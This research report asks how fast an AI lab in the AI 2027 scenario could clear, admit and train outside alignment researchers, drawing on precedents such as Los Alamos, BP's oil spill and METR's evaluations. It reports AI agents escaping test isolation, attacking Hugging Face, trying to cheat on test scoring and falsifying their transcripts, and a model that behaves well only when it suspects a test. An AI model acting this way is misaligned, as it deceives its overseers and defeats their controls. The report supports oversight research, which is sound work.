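| Limited access for a non-citizen | The agency responsible for the contract | Months, because the investigation comes first | Top Secret information; intelligence; nuclear weapons data; anything the US would not release to the person's country |
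| Export licence for a foreign employee | The Department of Commerce | Up to 90 days | Classified information |

Interim clearance suits the first intake best. Officials check the questionnaire, fingerprints and a few of the most informative records, then let the person start work while the full investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of people going through government vetting now start on this kind of provisional decision. Its target for most high-risk posts is 45 days, which agencies must meet by the end of September 2028. Even if they met it a year early, forty researchers who applied on 1 October would start in mid-November, after OpenBrain had shut down Agent-4 and trained Safer-1.

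An interim approval also depends on a clean file, so someone with a complicated history would return to the ordinary process, which has the longest wait. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage people from Silicon Valley, and it proposes more waivers for experts who pose little risk.

One-time access and recognition of existing clearances only help people who are already cleared. Some AI experts are, including staff at the national laboratories and at research contractors such as RAND and MITRE, but few people on OpenBrain's shortlist work there. The hundreds who arrive in December might be easier to clear than the forty who arrive in October. AI 2027 mentions that the government imposed some of OpenBrain's security measures on the companies behind it in the race. If those measures included clearances, many employees of the trailing companies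 would have had one since the summer and could transfer within days.

The fastest route is a decision by the President or the Department of Defense. The President's authority over classified information comes from the office itself, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered immediate interim Top Secret clearances, valid for up to six months, for White House staff on a list drawn up by his counsel. Six months would be long enough for OpenBrain. OpenBrain's clearance requirement is also partly a contract term, which the Department of Defense could amend in a day.

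So "quickly vets" is legally possible, but an order like this lets people in before the investigation has found anything, and the government accepts the risk. The investigation itself takes just as long.

### Researchers who are not citizens

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. The executive order allows foreigners with special expertise limited access to particular projects if investigators can examine the past ten years of their lives. The contractors' manual caps this access at Secret. A French interpretability researcher with a limited authorisation could not legally study Agent-4 if the government classified it as Top Secret.

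No count of alignment researchers by citizenship exists, but there are figures for AI research in general. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It inferred where the top fifth came from by where they took their first degree. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had taken that degree in China and 37% in the United States. This is a rough guide to citizenship, because some people who studied in China have since become American and some graduates of American universities are not citizens.

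The shortlist in the previous section had 60 people who were qualified, willing and free. If half of them are citizens, 30 remain, which is fewer than the first intake needs. If the field is twice as large as the public count suggests, 60 citizens remain, and OpenBrain has to recruit two out of every three. The half is a guess, but some reduction is certain because the shortlist included people living abroad who could move within weeks. Hiring non-American newcomers would also be hard to explain to the non-American staff whom OpenBrain pushed out in May.

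Export controls affect foreign staff even when the work isn't classified. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt, but sharing the technology with someone on a temporary visa may require a licence. Arms-export law has a more flexible rule for foreign companies that the US has authorised to receive unclassified military technology. A worker's nationality alone does not bar access if the worker's own government has cleared them or the employer has screened them for substantial contacts with certain countries. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes this rule as a possible model for AI labs.

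The US government may not be flexible. In June 2026 it barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the company's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic disabled the models, according to Fortune's *National Security* page. Officials who restricted those models would probably object to a foreigner examining Agent-4, which is far more capable.

Britain has a clearance system like the American one, and under a long-standing agreement each country accepts the other's clearances for information it has chosen to share. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute could therefore rely on British clearances instead of undergoing an American investigation. The United States would have to decide to share Agent-4 with Britain, which it had kept uninformed until the summer, but it has made that kind of decision before, for a more secret project.

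### The British scientists at Los Alamos

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged most of the British effort into the American Manhattan Project. The first British scientists, Otto Frisch and Ernest Titterton, reached the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, almost four months later, in December. Others followed through 1944, bringing the total to about two dozen.

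General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted the British government's assurance that it had cleared the scientists it sent, and did not investigate them himself. Several were refugees from the Nazis, and Britain gave them citizenship so that their nationality would not keep them out. Otto Frisch, an Austrian, became a British citizen within days so that he could travel. Joseph Rotblat refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves admitted him anyway.

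The vetting could be fast because Britain had vetted these people years earlier, when they joined its own bomb project. Most of the four months was spent assembling and moving the team. A government that had cleared its outside experts before a crisis would similarly be able to vet them quickly.

The newcomers contributed a lot for such a small group. James Tuck proposed shaping the explosives around the plutonium core into lenses that would focus the blast inwards. Geoffrey Taylor, a leading authority on fluids, explained how the boundary between two materials becomes unstable when one accelerates into the other, an instability that threatened the whole design. Rudolf Peierls took over the group that calculated how the core would be crushed, and Titterton worked on the electronics for the first test. Groves wrote in his memoir that the British contribution was "helpful but not vital", because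 there were too few of them. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division and worked with them every day, considered them essential to its work. Groves had reasons to play down foreign help, so Bethe is probably the better judge of the science.

Klaus Fuchs came with Peierls's group. He was a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933. The British interned him as an enemy alien in 1940, but Peierls hired him for the bomb project in 1941. Within months, Fuchs had offered his services to Soviet intelligence. MI5, the British security service, had reports that he was a communist, but weighed them against the need for physicists and let him stay. He became a British citizen in 1942. He went to New York in December 1943 and reached Los Alamos in August 1944, as the laboratory was reorganising around the plutonium bomb. During 1945 he gave a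 Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb's design.

Fuchs confessed in January 1950, more than eight years after he began spying. The first Soviet bomb, tested the previous August, was nearly a copy of the American one. In 1951 a congressional committee estimated that spying by Fuchs and others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

Fuchs had worked on secret research in Britain for two and a half years before he sailed to the United States, much longer than a modern clearance takes, and MI5 already knew the most important fact about him. More time would have helped only if someone had judged that fact differently or told the Americans about it. American vetting also failed to stop Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, US citizens whom the Army had cleared for Los Alamos and who passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

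### The cost of a leak and the cost of waiting

The security clearances of May 2027 similarly fail to catch a spy for Beijing at OpenBrain. The spy is not a Chinese national, and AI 2027 suggests that the motive could be blackmail, sympathy, or a mistaken belief about which country was receiving the secrets. The government catches the spy in August by wiretapping employees. The silo may therefore have no spies by October, and admitting forty strangers risks letting one in.

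The risk depends on how common spies are. Historians have identified at least four among the several thousand people who worked at Los Alamos, or roughly one in a thousand. If the rate among hastily vetted AI researchers is the same, the chance that the first intake includes at least one spy is about 4%, rising to 21% with another 200 people from the second intake. If the rate is ten times higher, because China is trying hard and the vetting is poor, the figures are 33% and 91%. These calculations treat each recruit as an independent risk. A foreign service that expected OpenBrain to recruit from a short list of well-known people could approach them in advance, so the true figure for the first intake may be higher.

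There are limits to the harm a spy could do. After the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain cut back its datacentres' internet connections so far that copying a newer model would take more than three months. A newcomer could still pass on research ideas, many of them simple enough to describe in conversation. But DeepCent is only two months behind in October, so a leak can't save it more than two months. Even at the pessimistic rate, a one-in-three chance of losing two months is an expected loss of about 20 days. By December the slowdown has used up OpenBrain's lead anyway. Leaked alignment ideas might also make the Chinese model safer, which would be good for everyone.

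Sabotage is the worse danger, because it has no such limit. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 through an employee's login, and Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the employee could have been helping willingly, under threat, or unknowingly. An honest researcher with a compromised laptop is enough for such a theft, and no background investigation would detect the compromise. The protection is to deny newcomers administrator privileges, whatever their clearance.

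The loss from waiting is easier to estimate. Holding the outside researchers back for 45 days uses up a quarter of their six months, including the weeks when the team questions Agent-4, and holding them back for 243 days uses up all six. If their expertise is useful at all, admitting the first intake on interim approvals while the full investigation continues is the better risk to take.

The argument is weaker for the second intake. Two hundred more people means five times as many potential spies as in the first forty, and each newcomer probably contributes less. They also arrive two months later, so OpenBrain could start checking the likely candidates in October.

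## Giving outside researchers access to a lab's models and records

A researcher with a clearance can enter OpenBrain's building, but their usefulness depends on what the company lets them see. Someone who can only send Agent-4 questions and read its replies has about the same access as a customer. OpenBrain's staff found the evidence against Agent-4 by adding noise to copies of it and probing its internal activity. An outsider would need at least that much access to check their conclusions.

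### What an outsider needs, and what it costs the company

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to build more advanced models: training did not reward the model for working against its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried to do so while working inside the company, and its overseers would notice any such plan in its reasoning. An outsider who wants to check all four needs the training records, the model, the logs of its work and its unedited reasoning, along with computing power to analyse all this and staff who can explain it.

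| Access | What an outsider can do with it | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its earlier versions and its unedited reasoning | Question it, compare versions, look for deception | Misuse of a model without its usual safeguards; rivals learning from its reasoning |
| Training records | Find out which behaviour the training rewarded | Exposing the methods behind its lead |
| Logs and internal discussions | See what the model did and what staff already suspected | Leaks of customer data, or of documents that could be used against it in court |
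| Computing power | Run experiments and search large amounts of data | Slower research of its own |
| Staff who answer questions | Learn how the records were made and what is missing from them | The time of people it can least spare |

Letting outsiders test a finished model is the easiest kind of access for a lab to grant, and for years it was the usual kind. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. The same would be true of Agent-4, which OpenBrain was using internally and had not released.

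Access to internal documents can matter as much as access to the model. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was allowed to read and which contained much more information. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

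Training records are the most dangerous thing to share because they could help a rival catch up. OpenBrain would worry about this more than most companies because DeepCent is two months behind. A small non-profit is also an easier target for attackers than a large company. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

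### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the models had behaved. The three organisations reached an agreement on 29 July, and METR and Redwood Research started work that evening.

The three outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they worked there for six days in total. They published their findings on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

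The outside researchers spent much of that time waiting for data. The models ran as many separate copies, called agents, which had coordinated through an improvised message board. OpenAI gave the researchers entries from the board and transcripts of the agents' work, but the first batch was far from complete. The appendix to METR (2026) lists the data they had on each visit.

| On site | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | What the outsiders could conclude |
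|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, rising to about 285 | About 150,000, rising to 1.2 million on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | How the agents reasoned and organised themselves, from transcripts that held about 30% of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A nearly complete account, covering over 90% of activity on the board |

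On 3 August the outsiders sent OpenAI a list of the extra data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. OpenAI said that collecting it would take substantial additional time and chose to go ahead with the existing data. By mid-August it had put together a nearly complete set. The delay came from finding and assembling the records, so forty investigators would have waited as long as three.

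OpenAI also let the outsiders speak in some depth with nine of its researchers. They used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the data, or about $22,000 per person per working day. At the same rate, forty newcomers would use about $27 million of computing power in a month, which is little for a company that trains leading models.

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for fixing the problem, and anything that happened after 13 July. The outside researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account except the terms of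 the work, and it removed some details of how that model had been trained.

Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They also found that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat on it, and that the agents knew the attack was outside their instructions. But the researchers could not say how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances.

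OpenBrain would need to answer those questions, because it plans to train a replacement for Agent-4 and has to know which part of the training to change. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation that covers the causes in training to take weeks or months. The slowdown ending allows about one month, and OpenBrain is already training Safer-1 during that time.

Two other limits of the investigation would be worse at OpenBrain. First, the outsiders relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they sometimes took a while to catch its errors. They could not rule out that it was misleading them, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Second, the agents had tampered with their own records, and over 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. These were all experiments and were easy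 to spot. Agent-4 is far more capable, and OpenBrain had put it in charge of much of the company's cybersecurity.

The investigation still suggests that outsiders can get access quickly when a lab wants them in the building. At OpenAI, they started on the day of the agreement. METR had published its ideas about how such an investigation should work only one day earlier, so neither side had a routine to follow.

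### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, usually for months, but is employed by an outside organisation. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed giving outsiders employee-level access and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators could observe training, talk to staff, and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

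Anthropic's first team with that level of access started work about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had admitted a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions on risk, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing what the company removed.

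Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report on those terms. Accenture, the consulting firm, was the first organisation Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, but its work is at an early stage. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

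OpenAI took about two months, signing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices and reports that Apollo's agreement covers six people for four months. He argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they don't provide employee-level access.

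While OpenAI was negotiating, it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them say they believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the evaluators will find it harder to get answers from staff, whatever their contracts allow. At OpenBrain, the removal of suspected whistleblowers in May would probably make this fear worse.

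By December 2026, much of the evidence about what deep access can achieve still came from work that began before the pledges. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

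METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

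Smaller projects have also produced results. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new weaknesses.

Some security specialists think six evaluators are too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs predicts that a team of that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Forty people could divide up the reading. But it took a month to get six people in, even though Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews in the previous year.

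That month probably overstates the delay in an emergency. The companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, which was one of the main points in dispute. OpenBrain would avoid that dispute with people who joined its staff and accepted its secrecy rules, but not with embedded evaluators who insisted on being able to report to METR or Congress. The arrangement that best protects outside oversight would therefore also take longer to negotiate.

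### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. This arrangement needed no office space. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies published their results in August.

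Anthropic and OpenAI each found problems in the other's models. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, while o3, which reasons at length before answering, behaved better than Claude Opus 4 overall. OpenAI found that the Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that the labs compared findings because "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone".

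The 2025 exercise is good evidence for the value of extra schools of thought, which Kokotajlo and colleagues consider important in the slowdown ending, but it is weak evidence about access. Neither company showed the other its training records or its newest unreleased models, and the tests could only reveal what a model did when prompted. A model like Agent-4, which behaves well whenever it suspects a test, might have passed. OpenBrain's rivals could run similar tests in October 2027 without entering the silo, if OpenBrain gave them a connection to a locked-down copy of the model. But OpenBrain would have to trust companies it was still racing, with much more at stake than in 2025.

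### Government scientists at BP

In 2010, the US government sent outside experts into BP, an oil company that was struggling to control its own technology. On 20 April, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people, and oil began to pour from BP's Macondo well, about 1,500 metres under the Gulf of Mexico. The oil flowed for 87 days while BP, working from Houston, directed the effort to stop it.

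The Minerals Management Service, the agency responsible for offshore drilling, never had more than four or five people in Houston to oversee this work. One of them compared it to standing in a hurricane. When senior officials asked two of the agency's employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire BP or another big oil company. The national commission on the disaster described these early weeks in its staff paper *Stopping the Spill* (2011) and in its final report.

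On 12 May, three weeks after the explosion, Energy Secretary Steven Chu arrived with a small group of scientists, including Tom Hunter, who ran Sandia National Laboratories, and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb. Staff from three national laboratories were also helping. Few of Chu's advisers knew much about deep-water drilling, so their job was mostly to question BP's plans.

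They didn't know how much oil was coming out, which was the most important number. The official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day until 27 May, but later estimates ranged from 53,000 to 62,000. The error affected decisions. In late May, BP tried to stop the well by pumping heavy drilling mud into it, which its engineers believed could not work if more than about 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. The attempt failed after three days, and BP suggested that the mud had escaped through damage deep inside the well. If that was true, a tight cap might force oil out through the seabed, so BP and the government became much more cautious about capping the well.

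BP had higher estimates of its own, and in 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by withholding them. Government scientists worked alongside BP's engineers throughout, but that did not guarantee them access to the data. OpenAI's researchers helped METR and Redwood, but OpenBrain's leadership had opposed the slowdown, and some of its staff might be no more forthcoming than BP.

After the failure in May, the government took more control, and BP needed its approval for each major step. In July, BP fitted a new cap with valves that could close the well completely. Chu's team postponed the test for a day or so to study the risks, and BP closed the valves on 15 July. The two sides had agreed that a pressure above 7,500 pounds per square inch would mean the well was sound and one below 6,000 would mean it was leaking underground, but the reading was about 6,600.

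Several government scientists wanted to reopen the well. Paul Hsieh, a groundwater specialist at the US Geological Survey, was working in California, more than 2,000 kilometres away. A colleague sent him a mobile phone photo of the pressure data. Hsieh worked overnight on a computer model and found that the reading fitted an intact well if the reservoir had lost more oil than people had assumed. The government decided to keep the valves closed for another day, then another, and the well never leaked again.

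The outsiders were more useful in July than in May, partly because they had more data and partly because they could refuse to let BP proceed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies, that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee can give the newcomers' findings that weight, but OpenBrain recruited the newcomers and decides which of their findings reach the committee.

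### Sending the material to the experts

Hsieh never had to go to Houston. Two months earlier, Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University in Indiana, had worked from even less evidence. BP released a 30-second video of the leak on 12 May, and within a day Wereley used it to estimate that about 70,000 barrels of oil were escaping each day. His estimate was too high, but much closer to the true rate than the official figure of 5,000. OpenBrain could similarly send researchers the evidence without relocating them.

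Giving outside researchers access would avoid much of the delay in recruiting and let people who would never join OpenBrain take part. The obvious material to send is what the alignment team already has: the memo, the noise experiments, the probe results and transcripts of the conversations with frozen copies of Agent-4. Outside interpretability researchers could read the copies' answers each day and suggest the next day's questions without needing the model itself.

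Sending material works best when the question is narrow and someone inside knows which data will answer it. Hsieh needed one set of pressure readings, but METR and Redwood needed over a million message-board entries and learned what was missing only by asking the people who had collected the data. An outsider reading a selection of OpenBrain's material would depend on whoever chose it. Readers of classified material would also need security clearances and secure rooms, unless the government declassified it.

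Kokotajlo has argued for much more openness. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he objected that secrecy leaves a small group of people, under pressure from a race, to decide whether an AI system is safe, and gives that group too much power. Outside scientists cannot correct mistakes they don't know about. His group went further in *AI 2040: Plan A* and proposed openness about everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The weights would not be shared because anyone who has them can run the model.

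The security objection is that a rival that knew OpenBrain's methods could train a comparable model without stealing the weights, and publication would give those methods to every rival at once. McCandlish's defence of Anthropic's redactions rests on the same worry. Kokotajlo himself used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he expected rivals to race about as hard as they could anyway, and the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not.

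His reply is stronger on announcing progress than on publishing methods. Rivals may already know that OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher, but knowing how to build one would save them months of work. *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on a deal between the United States and China to limit what either side can do with the other's methods, and OpenBrain has no such agreement in October 2027. If it published everything, DeepCent would be certain to get methods that a spy might fail to steal.

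OpenBrain can avoid most of that drawback by publishing selectively. The evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and its work on interpretability, would do little to speed up DeepCent's research and might persuade DeepCent to take its own model's behaviour more seriously. OpenBrain could keep secret its methods for making models more capable. But the two kinds of research are hard to separate when one model does both, often in the same transcript. Someone has to go through the material before it is released, and OpenAI took five days to return its comments and redactions on one draft from METR and Redwood.

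## Bringing new researchers up to speed

Researchers with a clearance and access to Agent-4's records still have to learn how to use the records. Ramp-up time is how long a newcomer needs to become as productive as an established member of the team. There is about a month between the committee's vote and Safer-1, so the first intake has two or three weeks at most to become useful.

Newcomers need to learn how OpenBrain works, including where the logs are, how to run an experiment on a copy of the model, and who remembers why a training run went wrong. They also need to learn the research problem, including how a model might deceive its testers, what evidence would reveal it, and which methods have already failed. An interpretability researcher from a university may understand the problem well but know nothing about OpenBrain's systems, while an engineer who has spent two years there making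 models faster may need to learn only the research problem.

### How long engineers take to learn a new project

Most measurements of ramp-up time come from software engineering and cover code and tools. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2015) used records of every change submitted by developers in eight large Microsoft product groups, several thousand people in all, to measure how long new hires took to submit their first change. Rastogi and colleagues note that new hires often need weeks or months to make a major contribution and match existing staff. According to *Reducing Onboarding Time*, DX's summary of their research, having a mentor, contact with the team and well-planned tasks all shorten the process.

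Data from four other software projects give more exact durations, based on how many tasks developers finished each month. Output levelled off within a few months in the three small and medium projects, but took up to 12 months in the large one. When adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, output had still not levelled off after three years.

Smaller studies fall in the same range. In *Assessing New Hires' Programming Productivity Through UMETRIX* (2023), a case study at several companies, the best new hires trained for about 14 weeks before moving to production code, a middle group trained for 18 to 24 weeks, and six others could not deliver their work on time. Experienced hires get up to speed faster. One experienced developer interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) felt confident after a month and in full control after two, while people with little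 or no work experience generally needed at least another month.

These figures probably overstate the time OpenBrain's recruits would need to learn its tools. Many of the hires in the figures were at the start of their careers, and their employers were not in a crisis. OpenBrain's AI systems also do all the coding, so a newcomer can describe an experiment and let Agent-3 set it up.

Experiments with today's AI assistants support part of that argument. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), many participants struggled with an unfamiliar set of technologies. Participants with an AI assistant found it easier to get started, and their median time to finish the first task was 30.7% shorter. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reviews a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI assistance raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers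 got most of the benefit, and senior developers who already knew the code got little or none.

Finishing a task is different from understanding a project, though. *LACY* (2026), a paper on teaching newcomers to find their way around code, cites an experiment in which everyone used AI tools. Experienced contributors gave expert-level insights 70% of the time, compared with 48% for less experienced people. The tools answered whatever people asked, but newcomers may not have known which questions would help them.

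People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Today's tools are much stronger, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. A newcomer at OpenBrain who feels up to speed after a week with Agent-3 could be wrong, and nobody around them would have time to check.

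None of these experiments measured ramp-up time. A reasonable guess is that a system like Agent-3 would cut the time to learn OpenBrain's tools from months to a week or two, because a newcomer can see whether an experiment runs. Learning the research problem from Agent-3 is riskier, because newcomers are even less able than the alignment team to spot its mistakes when they look plausible.

### Established alignment researchers

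People who already work on alignment get up to speed fastest because they know most of the research problem when they arrive. The best evidence comes from the METR and Redwood staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and from those who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI.

All of these people were useful within a month, but they may be unusually good. The companies also gave them a narrow question and staff to help. A recruit asked to decide how OpenBrain should train its next model would take longer to contribute.

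Their experience is also with models that are less capable than humans in most of the ways that matter for research. No one knows how much of that knowledge would transfer to a superhuman system.

In AI 2027, the main job of the first new researchers is to question frozen copies of Agent-4. This suits them well because it takes almost no knowledge of OpenBrain's code, so an interpretability expert could catch a contradiction on the first day. Deciding what the contradiction implies for training Safer-1, however, requires the company's training records and the people who understand them.

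### Machine-learning researchers from other fields

The shortlist has far fewer than "hundreds" of established researchers, so most of the second intake would have to come from other areas of machine learning. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the largest study of what happens when scientists change subject, covering about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020 and more than a million US patents.

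Hill and colleagues measured how far an author had moved from earlier work by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the author's recent work. The score runs from zero, for an identical mix of journals, to one, for no overlap. About 7% of papers by authors who had barely moved were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of papers by those who had moved furthest. The gap has grown over five decades, and it holds across fields, career stages and sources of funding.

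Weaker scientists might be more likely to change subject, so Hill and colleagues looked at events that scientists had not chosen. Some scientists had built on papers that were later retracted, which pushed them towards new topics, and their work lost impact too. The COVID-19 pandemic drew in researchers from almost every field. Papers about the virus attracted more citations than other papers, but their impact was lower the further their authors had moved from their earlier work.

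The pandemic closely parallels OpenBrain's emergency, with a sudden threat, plenty of attention, and many capable people who wanted to help, and the penalty persisted despite the urgency. But a language-model researcher who takes up interpretability already reads many of the same conference papers, so the move is much smaller than an economist's move to epidemiology. Citations also measure influence over years, so the figures can't be converted into a share of an insider's output during the first month. They do suggest that a newcomer's ideas will be less valuable than an equally talented specialist's.

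Training programmes show how long the move takes in alignment itself. MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a non-profit, pairs entrants with experienced researchers. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants for its winter 2023–24 programme, and the 63 successful ones worked for ten weeks under about 20 mentors. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors thought at the end that 77% of the scholars they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference. But scholars reported that their research taste, their judgement of which questions and directions are worth pursuing, had improved by only 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. Taste is the ability OpenBrain most needs from people when AI systems run the experiments.

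Thirty-six scholars stayed on for another four months, in an extension that ended six and a half months after the programme began. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that they felt they had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from having publishable results. About 75% eventually published a paper, blog post or code. The retrospective reports that 57% got a paper through peer review, but it describes this once as a share of all scholars and once as a share of those who published, which would be 43% of all scholars.

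MATS has a separate entry course for interpretability, the specialism that OpenBrain needs first. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, trained 30 people remotely for about a month, ending with a two-week research project in pairs. He then took ten of them into the main programme. OpenBrain could not spend a month training its second intake and then lose two-thirds of them.

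Anthropic's Fellows programme has similar timings. Its 2025 pilot was for 10 to 15 people and lasted six months, and the aim was for each to write a paper as first or joint first author. Anthropic has since shortened the programme to four months. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic says that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. It had earlier advertised that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers. The newer figure may be lower because it includes people who have not had time to finish, or because it counts only published work.

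Anthropic's fellows mostly use open-source models and publicly available services, so in four months they learn the research problem but not the company's internal systems. Over 35% of past fellows then joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety, which suggests the company thought at least a third of them were worth hiring by the end.

| Programme | Length | Published work | What they did next |
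|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 plus extension | 10 weeks, then 4 months | About 75% in some form | 61% in full-time AI safety work about five months later |
| MATS, first four programmes | Varied | 68% in some form | 78% in alignment work |
| Anthropic Fellows, since 2025 | 4 months (6 in the pilot) | Over 65% | Over 35% hired by Anthropic |

The results for the first four MATS programmes come from the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey that 46% of alumni answered. People with good news are more likely to reply, so the true rates are probably lower. The most common publication was a LessWrong forum post, which takes much less time to write than a conference paper.

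In a later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, at least 64% of respondents from each cohort from 4.0 to 7.1 had published something, compared with 40% and 33% from the two most recent cohorts. Those two cohorts had only 15 and 18 respondents, but the pattern is what one would expect if papers take months to appear.

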